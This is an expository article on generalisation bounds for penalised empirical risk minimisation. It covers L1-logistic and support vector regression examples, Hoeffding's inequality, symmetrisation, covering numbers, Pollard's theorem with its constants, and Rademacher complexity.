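# Generalisation bounds for penalised empirical risk minimisation: covering numbers, pseudo-dimension and the complexity penalty

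## Penalised learning and what a generalisation bound says

Penalised empirical risk minimisation methods choose a prediction function by balancing its error on a training sample against its complexity. Examples include ridge regression, the lasso, penalised logistic regression and support vector machines. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the chosen function can do on new data than some benchmark. The limit depends on the number of training examples and the richness of the set of functions the method can choose from. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out the principle behind these methods, which they called structural risk minimisation, in a 1974 book.

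### Risk, excess risk and guarantees

The data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, usually a vector of d features, and each y is a label, either a class or a number. The theory assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution, and that future examples will come from the same distribution. A loss function ℓ(y, f(x)) puts a price on predicting f(x) when the label turns out to be y. The risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a new example, and the empirical risk R̂(f) is its average loss on the training sample:

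R(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))]  and  R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Anyone who holds the sample can compute R̂(f), whereas R(f) depends on the unknown distribution.

Excess risk is the risk of the learned function f̂ minus the risk of the best function in some comparison set. If the comparison set contains every possible function, the best attainable value is the Bayes risk R\*, which is usually above zero because labels are partly random. A method that picks f̂ from a class F then has an excess risk with two parts:

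R(f̂) − R\* = [R(f̂) − inf_F R] + [inf_F R − R\*].

The estimation error, in the left bracket, is random because f̂ depends on the sample, and it typically shrinks as n grows. The approximation error, in the right bracket, is fixed, so more data does not reduce it. Enlarging F lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. Nagler (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describes tuning a learning method as entirely a matter of managing this trade-off. Generalisation bounds deal with the estimation error.

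A typical bound gives a number ε(n, δ) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the estimation error is at most ε(n, δ). Suppose a hundred laboratories each collect their own n examples and run the same method. At δ = 0.05, we should expect at most five of them to get a function with excess risk above ε, and no laboratory can tell from the bound whether it is one of them. Such a statement holds at every n, with explicit constants. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, contrasts it with the usual asymptotic statement of a convergence rate, which leaves the constant unspecified and may hold only beyond some unknown sample size. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, points out that a valid bound can still be vacuous, for instance when it exceeds 1 for a loss that is never above 1.

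Some restriction on F is unavoidable. If there are 2n possible inputs, all equally likely and each with a fixed label of +1 or −1, a sample of n examples reveals at most half of the labels. On each unseen input, any rule is wrong for half of the possible labellings. Nagler uses this argument to prove that for every n and every learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which the algorithm misclassifies at least a quarter of new examples on average, although some other algorithm makes no mistakes on it.

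### The penalised objective and two learners

Penalised empirical risk minimisation chooses the function that minimises

R̂(f) + λΩ(f),

where Ω(f) ≥ 0 measures the complexity of f and the penalty weight λ > 0 sets the price of complexity. Two learners will serve as running examples.

L1-penalised logistic regression predicts a label y that is 0 or 1. It models the probability that y = 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)), where θ is a vector of d weights, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. Written out, the objective is

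(1/n) Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(θ·xᵢ)) − yᵢ θ·xᵢ] + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, maximises the total log-likelihood minus α times the same penalty, which is the same problem with λ = α/n. The L1 penalty tends to set many weights exactly to zero, so it suits problems in which most features are irrelevant. A bound on the logistic risk also bounds the error rate, because the model assigns the true label of a misclassified example a probability of at most one half, which gives a logistic loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693. A logistic risk of 0.2 therefore implies an error rate of at most 0.2/0.693, or about 29 per cent.

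Support vector regression predicts a number. Its loss, max(0, |y − f(x)| − τ), ignores errors smaller than a tube width τ and grows linearly beyond it. With τ = 0.1 and a true value of 2, a prediction of 2.07 costs nothing and a prediction of 2.35 costs 0.25. The objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| − τ) + λ‖f‖².

Here f ranges over a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the function space generated by a kernel k(x, x′), which measures the similarity of two inputs. A function of the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x) has squared norm Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). For the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, the functions are f(x) = w·x and the norm is the Euclidean length of w. Many presentations instead minimise ½‖f‖² + C·R̂(f), which is equivalent to setting λ = 1/(2C).

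### The constrained form

One can also impose the trade-off as a constraint, by minimising R̂(f) subject to Ω(f) ≤ B. Mathematicians who work on inverse problems call the penalised form Tikhonov regularisation and the constrained form Ivanov regularisation. The constrained form is more convenient for proofs because it fixes in advance the class from which f̂ comes, and *Ivanov-Regularised Least-Squares Estimators over Large RKHSs and Their Interpolation Spaces* (2017) states that it gives the greatest control over that class. In practice most people use the penalised form because it is usually easier to optimise.

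Every penalised solution solves a constrained problem, with no assumptions at all. Let f̂ minimise R̂ + λΩ and set B = Ω(f̂). Any g with Ω(g) ≤ B then satisfies

R̂(g) ≥ R̂(f̂) + λ[Ω(f̂) − Ω(g)] ≥ R̂(f̂),

so nothing inside the constraint fits the sample better than f̂ does.

The converse requires convexity. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) gives conditions under which one can switch between the two forms: R̂ and Ω are convex, the minima exist, the constraint binds, and a regularity condition holds, such as that some function has Ω(f) < B. If the penalty is a norm and B > 0, the zero function satisfies this last condition. The matching λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which is the rate at which the lowest attainable empirical risk falls as B rises. Both running examples are convex. Without convexity the correspondence can fail, and *Necessary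 conditions for variational regularization schemes* (2012) gives an example in one real variable where the unique constrained minimiser is not a penalised minimiser.

A logistic regression with one weight illustrates the correspondence. Suppose the only feature equals 1 in every example and 80 per cent of the labels are 1. Without a penalty, the fitted probability is 0.8 and the weight is log 4 ≈ 1.386. With penalty weight λ < 0.3, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a fitted probability of 0.8 − λ. So λ = 0.1 gives a probability of 0.7 and a weight of log(7/3) ≈ 0.847, which is also the solution of the constrained problem with B = 0.847. If 75 per cent of the labels in another sample are 1, the same λ gives a weight of 0.619. The B that matches a given λ therefore varies with the sample, so a theorem about a ball of fixed radius does not automatically apply to a learner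 with a fixed λ.

### From uniform deviation to a guarantee

For a single function chosen before anyone sees the data, the law of large numbers makes R̂(f) close to R(f). This argument does not apply to the learned function, because we use the same sample to select it and to measure its fit. For example, if 1,024 functions each label ten examples by independent fair coin flips, each has a risk of one half, but the chance that at least one gets all ten labels right is about 63 per cent. Empirical risk minimisation would pick such a function.

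The standard remedy is to control all the functions at once. The uniform deviation of a class F is the largest gap |R(f) − R̂(f)| over f in F. Suppose it is at most ε, let f̂ minimise the empirical risk over F, and let f\* minimise the risk over F. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f\*) + ε ≤ R(f\*) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because f̂ fits the sample at least as well as f\* does, and the outer two apply the uniform deviation, once to f̂ and once to f\*. If no function attains the lowest risk, the same argument works for functions that come arbitrarily close to it. If the optimisation algorithm stops before reaching the minimum, Bach adds the amount by which the empirical risk exceeds that minimum to the right-hand side.

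The lemma is pure arithmetic. Probability is needed only to show that the uniform deviation is small, and covering numbers are one of the main tools for this. The lemma's bound is loose because it adds the worst cases of two sampling errors, R̂(f\*) − R(f\*) and R̂(f̂) − R(f̂). As van der Laan sets out, the excess risk is at most the difference between these errors, which largely cancel when f̂ is close to f\*.

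### Classes of unbounded complexity

Penalties matter most when F is too rich for its uniform deviation to be small. To make this exact, we use a measure of capacity, which is a number that grows with the richness of a class. F has unbounded complexity with respect to that measure if F is a union of nested classes F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ F₃ ⊂ … and the measure is finite for each Fₖ but infinite for F. The definition names the measure because a class can have infinite capacity by one measure and finite capacity by another.

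Growing dimension is one source of unbounded complexity. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest number of points on which its functions can realise every pattern of above and below some fixed thresholds. For polynomials in one variable of degree at most k, it is k + 1, the same as the number of coefficients. The union over all degrees has infinite pseudo-dimension, since for any number of points, polynomials of some degree can realise every pattern.

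A linear class with no limit on the norm is unbounded in another way. The functions θ·x on d features have pseudo-dimension d whatever the norm of θ, but their covering number is infinite because no finite set of them comes within a fixed distance of all the others. The uniform deviation of the logistic loss is generally infinite too. If θ = tu for a fixed direction u, then for large t the risk R grows like t times the true average amount by which u·x falls on the wrong side of zero, and the empirical risk R̂ grows like t times the sample average of that amount. Unless the two averages agree in every direction, the gap between R and R̂ grows without limit in t for some u, whatever n is. The nested classes here are norm balls, which contain the functions with norm at most B, for growing B.

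Support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel combines both sources of unbounded complexity, since its function space has infinite dimension and its objective sets no explicit limit on the norm. Limiting the norm is enough to control the complexity, because norm balls in that space have finite fat-shattering dimension. This dimension is defined like the pseudo-dimension, except that each value must clear its threshold by a margin γ. *Learnability Beyond Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) presents its finiteness as the condition for learnability in regression, just as finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the counterpart for yes-or-no functions, is the condition in classification. For a whole class of unbounded complexity, a guarantee has to let the error depend on the complexity of the function used for comparison, as oracle inequalities do.

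### How unpenalised minimisation breaks down

Through any n points with distinct inputs there passes a polynomial of degree n − 1:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (x − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ).

At x = xᵢ every term vanishes except the one containing yᵢ, which equals yᵢ, so the empirical risk is zero whatever the labels are. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability, independent of x. Under the squared loss, the best prediction is 0 everywhere, with a risk of 1. The interpolating polynomial has an empirical risk of 0 but a risk of 1 + E[f̂(x)²]. The uniform deviation over polynomials of all degrees is therefore at least 1 for any sample size, so the 2ε lemma gives no useful bound.

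Test error starts to rise well before the fit is exact. Bach generated 20 points with x uniform on [−1, 1] and y equal to x² − ½ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation ¼, and fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 to 14 by least squares. Training error fell steadily as the degree rose, while test error fell and then climbed. In linear regression with more features than examples, however, the interpolating solution of smallest norm can have vanishing excess risk if the covariance of the features is favourable, which is called benign overfitting. In the polynomial example, we lose the guarantee that comes from bounding the uniform deviation, which covers every function in the class.

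Logistic regression can fail even when the number of weights is fixed. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the data are separable if some direction u satisfies yᵢ u·xᵢ > 0 for every training example. For separable data, the empirical risk at θ = tu falls towards zero as t grows but never reaches it, so no minimiser exists. If a training example has yᵢ u·xᵢ = 0.5 and a new example has y u·x = −0.5, their losses at t = 10 are 0.0067 and 5.0. At t = 100 the training example's loss is negligible and the new example's loss is 50.

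Noise in the labels does not prevent this. If the n input vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, the data are separable under every possible labelling. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model. Gradient descent sends the norm of the weights to infinity while their direction converges to the maximum-margin separating direction, and the logistic risk goes to infinity too. The misclassification rate depends only on the direction of the weights, so it cannot diverge in this way, but the predicted probabilities stay wrong by an amount bounded away from zero.

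Stopping gradient descent early helps. After t steps of a sufficiently small size s, Wu and colleagues show, the norm of the weights is within a factor of 0.585 to 3.415 of the norm of the minimiser under the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², with λ = 1/(st). An explicit penalty restores the minimiser itself, and a comparison with the zero function shows how far away it can lie. For L1-penalised logistic regression,

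λ‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ R̂(θ̂) + λ‖θ̂‖₁ ≤ R̂(0) = log 2,

so ‖θ̂‖₁ is at most (log 2)/λ, which is 69.3 for λ = 0.01. For support vector regression with labels between −1 and 1, τ = 0.1 and the same λ, the zero function has an empirical risk of at most 0.9, and the norm of f̂ is at most √(0.9/0.01) ≈ 9.5. Both limits hold for every sample, separable or not, but they can be very loose: in the one-weight example, λ = 0.1 allows a weight of up to 6.9, and the fitted weight was 0.847.

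## Hoeffding's inequality, symmetrisation and covering numbers

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk for one function, and the union bound extends it to any finite class. Infinite classes also need symmetrisation and covering numbers. Symmetrisation replaces the unknown risk with quantities that depend only on function values at sample points. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class at those points. David Pollard's 1984 book *Convergence of Stochastic Processes* contains the theorem that combines the two.

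### One function, fixed in advance

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent random variables, with Zᵢ always between aᵢ and bᵢ. For every t > 0,

P(|Σᵢ Zᵢ − E Σᵢ Zᵢ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Wassily Hoeffding published this result in 1963 in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*. If Zᵢ is the loss of a fixed function f on the i-th example, and the loss lies in [0, 1], then taking t = nε gives

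P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014.

Let S be the sum of the centred variables Cᵢ = Zᵢ − E Zᵢ. For any s > 0, the event S ≥ t is the same as exp(sS) ≥ exp(st), so Markov's inequality gives P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st) E exp(sS). By independence, the last expectation is the product of the terms E exp(sCᵢ), and each term is at most exp(s²(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8). This bound holds because log E exp(sC) and its first derivative in s vanish at s = 0, while its second derivative is the variance of C under a reweighted distribution on the same interval. A variable on an interval of length c has variance at most c²/4, so integrating twice gives log E exp(sC) ≤ s²c²/8. The best choice of s is 4t/Σᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)², which yields P(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²). The same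 bound holds for −S, and adding the two gives the factor 2.

Hoeffding's bound depends only on the endpoints of the range, so it ignores the variance. For a classifier with an error rate of 5 per cent, the normal approximation puts the error rate on 10,000 examples within 0.0043 of the truth 95 per cent of the time, about a third of the 0.014 that Hoeffding's inequality gives. For an error rate of one half, where the variance is greatest, the normal approximation gives 0.0098. Bentkus (2004) recounts in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that the inequalities were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

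Hoeffding's inequality assumes independence, a bounded loss, and a function that does not depend on the sample. Independence can fail when people use the training data to decide what else goes into the training set. In *RUBRIC*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank synthetic examples of a rare class, such as fraudulent transactions, and keep the best ones for training. Their risk bound assumes that the selection uses one part of the real data and the fitting uses another, independent part. They do not claim the bound for the version of their algorithm that uses the same data for both.

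The logistic loss is bounded only if the weights are bounded. If every feature lies in [−1, 1] and ‖θ‖₁ ≤ B, then θ·x lies between −B and B, and the loss for either label lies in an interval of length B. With B = 5, the deviation of 0.014 becomes 0.068. Unbounded losses need other inequalities because Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded range.

A learned function violates the third premise because it depends on the sample. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) therefore bounds the gap between population and sample averages for a whole class of models at once, not just for the one the boosting algorithm built.

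### Finite classes and the union bound

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For N functions chosen before anyone sees the data, this union bound and Hoeffding's inequality give

P(max |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²),

so with probability at least 1 − δ the uniform deviation is below √(log(2N/δ)/(2n)). A million functions at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 give 0.030, about twice the value for one function. Even 10¹⁰⁰ functions would give only 0.108, because N enters through its logarithm.

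The exponential tail makes this possible. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a deviation of 0.022 for one function at the same n and δ. For a million functions, the failure probability for each would have to be 0.05/1,000,000, which raises the deviation to 22. That is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1.

With infinitely many functions, the right-hand side is infinite for every n, so the union bound is vacuous. This happens because it adds the probabilities of events that largely overlap. For example, the predictors 0.5x and 0.5000001x have large deviations on almost exactly the same samples, but the union bound adds both probabilities in full.

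One repair is to apply the union bound to a finite set of representatives. If every loss function in the class lies within η of some representative at every possible input, replacing a function by its representative changes R and R̂ by at most η each. The uniform deviation of the class is therefore at most that of the representatives plus 2η. This works for some classes, but it fails for the threshold functions on [0, 1], which equal 1 when x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Any two of them differ by 1 at the inputs between their thresholds, so no finite set of representatives exists when η < ½. On a sample of n distinct points, however, the threshold functions produce only n + 1 different patterns of values. These patterns are enough to determine R̂ but not R, which also depends on inputs outside the sample.

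### The ghost sample

Symmetrisation removes the risk R from the problem. Let G be the loss class, which contains the functions g(z) = ℓ(y, f(x)) for f in F, with z = (x, y), and suppose that |g(z)| ≤ M for all g in G and all z. Write R(g) for the expectation of g and R̂(g) for its average over the sample, which are the risk and empirical risk of the corresponding f.

Now imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, independent of the first. Nobody collects this ghost sample, which exists only in the proof. Let R̂′(g) be the average of g over it. If n ≥ 8M²/ε², then

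P(sup |R̂(g) − R(g)| > ε) ≤ 2 P(sup |R̂(g) − R̂′(g)| > ε/2),

where both suprema run over G.

To prove this, suppose that the first sample produces a deviation above ε, and let g\* be a function with |R̂(g\*) − R(g\*)| > ε. Since g\* depends on the first sample but not on the ghost sample, we can treat it as fixed when the ghost sample is drawn. Its ghost average then has variance at most M²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the ghost average misses R(g\*) by more than ε/2 with probability at most 4M²/(nε²), which is at most one half under the condition on n. Otherwise it lies within ε/2 of R(g\*), and so differs from R̂(g\*) by more than ε/2. Given a deviation above ε on the first sample, the two averages therefore differ by more than ε/2 with probability at least one half, which gives the stated inequality.

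Pollard's bound also holds without the condition on n. For n below 8M²/ε², the bound is at least 8 exp(−1/16), about 7.5, and a probability is at most 1.

Other versions of the lemma assume different ranges and so have different conditions. Latorre (2014), in *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy*, takes functions with values in [0, 1], whose variance is at most ¼, and needs n ≥ 2/ε². *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) bounds only how far the risk exceeds the empirical risk, so it can use a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which halves the requirement to n ≥ 1/ε² for losses in [0, 1].

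### Random signs

The difference between the two averages is (1/n) Σᵢ [g(zᵢ) − g(z′ᵢ)]. Exchanging zᵢ with z′ᵢ does not change the joint distribution of the two samples, because all 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution. It does reverse the sign of the i-th term. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each i and swap the pair on tails without changing any probability. If σ₁, …, σₙ are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, the supremum of

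|(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [g(zᵢ) − g(z′ᵢ)]|

has the same distribution as the supremum of |R̂(g) − R̂′(g)|.

If this quantity exceeds ε/2 for some g, then either the part that involves the zᵢ or the part that involves the z′ᵢ exceeds ε/4 in absolute value. The two parts have the same distribution, so the union bound gives another factor of 2. Together the two steps show that

P(sup |R̂(g) − R(g)| > ε) ≤ 4 P(sup |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ)| > ε/4).

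The right-hand side no longer involves the ghost sample. Once we fix the sample, only the signs are random, and each g matters only through its n values g(z₁), …, g(zₙ). Functions that agree on the sample are therefore interchangeable, and functions that nearly agree on it are nearly interchangeable.

These steps rely on a measurability condition, because events defined by a supremum over uncountably many functions may have no well-defined probability. Latorre assumes this condition and notes that most practical examples satisfy it easily.

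### Covering numbers

An η-cover of a class F is a finite set of functions such that every f in F lies within distance η of at least one of them. The covering number N(η, F) is the size of the smallest η-cover, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Both depend on how we measure distance. Three common distances use only the values at the sample points:

d₁(f, g) = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|,

d₂(f, g) = [(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²]^½,

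d∞(f, g) = maxᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|.

An average is at most the corresponding root mean square, which is at most the maximum, so d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d∞. An η-cover in a larger distance is therefore an η-cover in a smaller one, so N₁(η) ≤ N₂(η) ≤ N∞(η).

The linear functions x ↦ wx with w in [−1, 1] show how the three covering numbers differ. The d₁ distance between the functions with weights w and w′ is |w − w′| times the average of |xᵢ|. In this distance the class is a line segment whose length is twice that average, and a ball of radius η covers a piece of length at most 2η. Hence N₁(η) is the average of |xᵢ| divided by η, rounded up. For N₂ and N∞, the root mean square and the maximum of |xᵢ| replace the average. For the four inputs 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 1, the average is 0.4, the root mean square is 0.534 and the maximum is 1. At η = 0.1, the covering numbers are therefore N₁ = 4, N₂ = 6 and N∞ = 10,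 although the class contains infinitely many functions.

All three distances are weaker than the one used in the direct argument for representatives, which is the largest difference over the whole input space. The choice of distance still matters in current research. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) derives risk bounds for transformers that classify from examples in a prompt. It controls the generalisation error by entropy on the sample, whereas the earlier inequalities for deep networks that it cites use maximum-distance entropy over all inputs.

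The functions in a cover need not belong to F. Requiring this can make the smallest cover larger, but Latorre notes that a cover from inside F at distance η needs no more functions than an unrestricted cover at distance η/2. Replacing each function in the unrestricted cover with any member of F within η/2 of it gives a cover from inside F at distance η.

Packing numbers are often easier to bound. The packing number D(η) is the largest number of functions in F that are pairwise more than η apart. It satisfies

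D(2η) ≤ N(η) ≤ D(η).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest packing is itself a cover. If some function were more than η from all its members, we could add that function to the packing. The left-hand inequality holds because two functions more than 2η apart cannot both lie within η of the same function, so a cover needs a different function for each member of a 2η-packing. In the four-point example with d₁, D(0.2) = 4, N₁(0.1) = 4 and D(0.1) = 8.

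Bounding a covering number through a packing number can lose a factor of 2 in the scale η. In *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) attribute to this loss a factor-of-2 gap between the known upper and lower limits on the accuracy of uniform convergence. They remove the gap by constructing covers directly, using functions that may lie outside the class.

To apply covers to a learner, we need to pass from the predictors F to the loss class G. Suppose that the loss has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that changing the prediction by u changes the loss by at most Lu. The losses of the functions in an η-cover of F then form an Lη-cover of G, in any of the three distances, so

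N(Lη, G) ≤ N(η, F).

The logistic loss, as a function of θ·x, and the tube loss of support vector regression both have Lipschitz constant L = 1. For the squared loss with labels and predictions in [0, 1], L = 2, so a cover of F at scale η/2 gives a cover of G at scale η.

### Growth functions and covering numbers

For classes of functions with values 0 and 1, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used a simpler count. The growth function Δ(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on n points. Two different labellings are 1 apart at some point, so if η < ½, each function in a d∞ cover can be within η of only one of them. N∞(η) on a given sample therefore equals the number of labellings there, and Δ(n) is the largest such number over all samples of size n. Classes of real-valued functions generally produce infinitely many sets of values, as the class x ↦ wx does even on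 one non-zero input, so covering numbers replace the growth function.

Even for binary classes, N₁ can be much smaller than Δ(n). Threshold functions, for example, produce 10,001 labellings of 10,000 distinct points. When the labellings are listed in order, neighbours differ at one point, so they are 1/10,000 apart in d₁. At η = 0.01, each function in the cover can cover at most 201 consecutive labellings, and 50 functions cover them all. As n increases, the growth function keeps rising, but N₁(0.01) stays at about 50.

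### Pollard's theorem

For a loss class G with |g| ≤ M, Pollard's theorem states that

P(sup |R̂(g) − R(g)| > ε) ≤ 8 E[N₁(ε/8, G)] exp(−nε²/(128M²)).

The expectation is over the sample because N₁ depends on the sample points. Latorre proves the result for functions with values in [0, 1], and the argument for the general case is the same.

After symmetrisation, it remains to bound the probability that some signed average (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) exceeds ε/4 in absolute value. Fix the sample, and let g₁, …, g_N be a smallest ε/8-cover of G in the distance d₁ on that sample. If a function in the cover takes values outside [−M, M], we can cut them off at ±M without moving it further from any member of G. For every g there is a gⱼ within ε/8, and

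|(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ)| ≤ |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ gⱼ(zᵢ)| + (1/n) Σᵢ |g(zᵢ) − gⱼ(zᵢ)|.

The last term is d₁(g, gⱼ), which is at most ε/8. So if the left-hand side exceeds ε/4 for some g in the infinite class, the signed average of at least one gⱼ exceeds ε/8. The signs don't change the absolute values of the differences, so a cover in the weakest of the three distances is sufficient.

Each gⱼ depends on the sample but not on the signs. Given the sample, the terms σᵢgⱼ(zᵢ) are independent, have mean zero and lie in [−M, M], an interval of length 2M. Hoeffding's inequality with t = nε/8 gives

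2 exp(−2(nε/8)²/(4nM²)) = 2 exp(−nε²/(128M²)).

The union bound over the cover multiplies this by N₁(ε/8, G), and averaging over samples replaces N₁ by its expectation. Multiplying by the factor 4 from symmetrisation completes the proof.

By the 2ε lemma, the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser within F can exceed ε only if the uniform deviation exceeds ε/2. This excess risk therefore exceeds ε with probability at most 8 E[N₁(ε/16, G)] exp(−nε²/(512M²)).

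The bound tends to zero as n grows if the metric entropy grows more slowly than n, uniformly over samples. Scales coarser than an eighth of the deviation can also work. Aiyer and colleagues cite a classical result of Richard Dudley and co-authors, which shows that if the entropy in d∞ at scale γ/2 grows slowly, the uniform deviation falls to γ plus an arbitrarily small amount. That result guarantees convergence, while Pollard's theorem also gives a probability for each n.

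### The constants

The constants 8 and 128 come from the following steps.

| Step | Factor in the probability | Deviation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the risk by the ghost average | 2 | ε/2 |
| Add signs and separate the two samples | 2 | ε/4 |
| Replace each function by one in the cover | N₁(ε/8) | ε/8 |
| Apply Hoeffding's inequality to both tails | 2 | none |

The three factors of 2 multiply to 8. In the exponent, the eightfold reduction of ε contributes 64, the squared interval length (2M)² contributes 4M², and the 2 in Hoeffding's inequality divides their product, giving 128M². The factor 8 hardly matters because only its logarithm affects the sample size. The 128 matters a great deal, since the number of examples needed for a given ε and δ is

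n = (128M²/ε²) log(8N/δ),

where N is an upper limit on the covering number that holds for every sample.

Published versions define M differently. Here M bounds |g|, but some authors assume that g lies between 0 and M. Latorre gives exp(−nε²/128) for functions in [0, 1], which corresponds to M = 1. Subtracting ½ from every function makes |g| ≤ ½ without changing the uniform deviation or the covering number. The theorem with M = ½ then gives exp(−nε²/32), so the same guarantee needs a quarter as many examples. This exponent is 64 times smaller than the one in exp(−2nε²), the bound for a single function in [0, 1], because ε is reduced by a factor of 8 and then squared.

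The conditions on the sample size also vary. *On the uniform convergence of empirical norms and inner products* (2013) attributes to Pollard a symmetrisation inequality with the same factor of 4 and the same quarter of the deviation. That inequality requires a deviation of at least 11.3R/√n, where R is the largest norm of a function in the class, whereas the argument above requires only ε ≥ 2.83M/√n.

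Binary classes need no cover, because the union bound can run over the labellings. The deviation then stays at ε/4, and Latorre obtains 8Δ(n) exp(−nε²/32) without shifting the functions. For the threshold functions with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives a uniform deviation of 0.21, and shifting the functions by ½ lowers it to 0.11. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant Pascal Massart proved in 1990, gives 2 exp(−2nε²) for all thresholds at once, and so a deviation of 0.014. For this class, at least, the general method overstates the deviation by a factor of eight or more.

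### A linear class worked through

For the predictors x ↦ wx with w and x in [−1, 1] and labels y in [−1, 1], the absolute loss |y − wx| lies in [0, 2], so we can use M = 1 after subtracting 1. The loss is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction wx, and the average of |xᵢ| is at most 1 for any sample, so N₁(ε/8, G) is at most ⌈8/ε⌉.

For ε = 0.1, the cover contains 80 functions. Pollard's theorem then gives a failure probability of at most 640 exp(−n/12,800), which falls to 0.05 at about n = 121,000. With 10,000 examples and the same failure probability, the theorem guarantees a uniform deviation of at most 0.33.

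This class is simple enough for the direct argument, without symmetrisation. Weights at spacing ε/2 put every predictor within ε/4 of a representative at every input in [−1, 1], not just at the sample points. For ε = 0.1 this takes 40 representatives. If some predictor has a deviation above ε, some representative has one above ε/2, and Hoeffding's inequality for a loss in [0, 2] gives a failure probability of at most 80 exp(−n/800). About 5,900 examples are now enough for ε = 0.1, and at n = 10,000 the bound on the deviation is 0.078. Symmetrisation therefore gives a looser bound than necessary when a class has small covers over the whole input space. It is useful for classes such as the threshold functions, which have no such covers.

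With d weights instead of one, the grid must span d dimensions, and the covering number grows like (1/ε)^d. Latorre proves such a bound for any class whose parameters lie in a bounded subset of d-dimensional space, provided that the functions change at most in proportion to the parameters. The metric entropy is then of order d log(1/ε), so the sample size the theorem requires grows in proportion to d. Limiting the norm of the weights can give bounds that depend much less on d.

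### McDiarmid's inequality

One can also treat the uniform deviation as a single random quantity and ask how far it strays from its own average. McDiarmid's inequality, also known as the bounded differences inequality, generalises Hoeffding's from sums to other functions of independent variables. Suppose that changing the i-th variable alone changes φ(Z₁, …, Zₙ) by at most cᵢ. Then

P(φ − E φ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σᵢ cᵢ²),

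and the same bound holds for φ − E φ ≤ −t. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, proves both with martingales, which here track how the expected value of φ changes as one learns the variables one at a time. A sum of variables with ranges [aᵢ, bᵢ] has cᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ, which gives Hoeffding's inequality back.

Let φ be the supremum of R(g) − R̂(g) over a loss class with values in [a, b]. Replacing one training example changes every R̂(g) by at most (b − a)/n, so it changes φ by at most the same amount. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, φ exceeds its expectation by at most (b − a)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)). This bound on the deviation does not depend on how rich the class is, which affects only the expectation of φ.

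Symmetrisation bounds that expectation with less loss than it does for probabilities. Kakade, in *Bounded Differences, Rademacher Averages, and ℓ1 Regularization*, writes R(g) as the expected average over a ghost sample. The supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum, so Chebyshev's inequality is unnecessary. Adding signs and separating the samples then gives

E sup [R(g) − R̂(g)] ≤ 2 Rad(G), with Rad(G) = E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ).

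Rad(G) is the Rademacher complexity of the loss class, a measure of how well the values of its functions can match random signs. The same bound holds for R̂(g) − R(g).

Covering numbers can also be used to bound Rad(G). Replacing a function by a nearby one in an η-cover changes its signed average by at most η, and the expected maximum of N signed averages with |g| ≤ M is at most M√(2 log N/n). Hence, if N₁(η, G) ≤ N for every sample, Rad(G) ≤ η + M√(2 log N/n). Chaining refines this bound by combining covers at many scales. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) uses chaining to bound the Rademacher complexity on every sample, then derives a bound on the uniform deviation by symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality.

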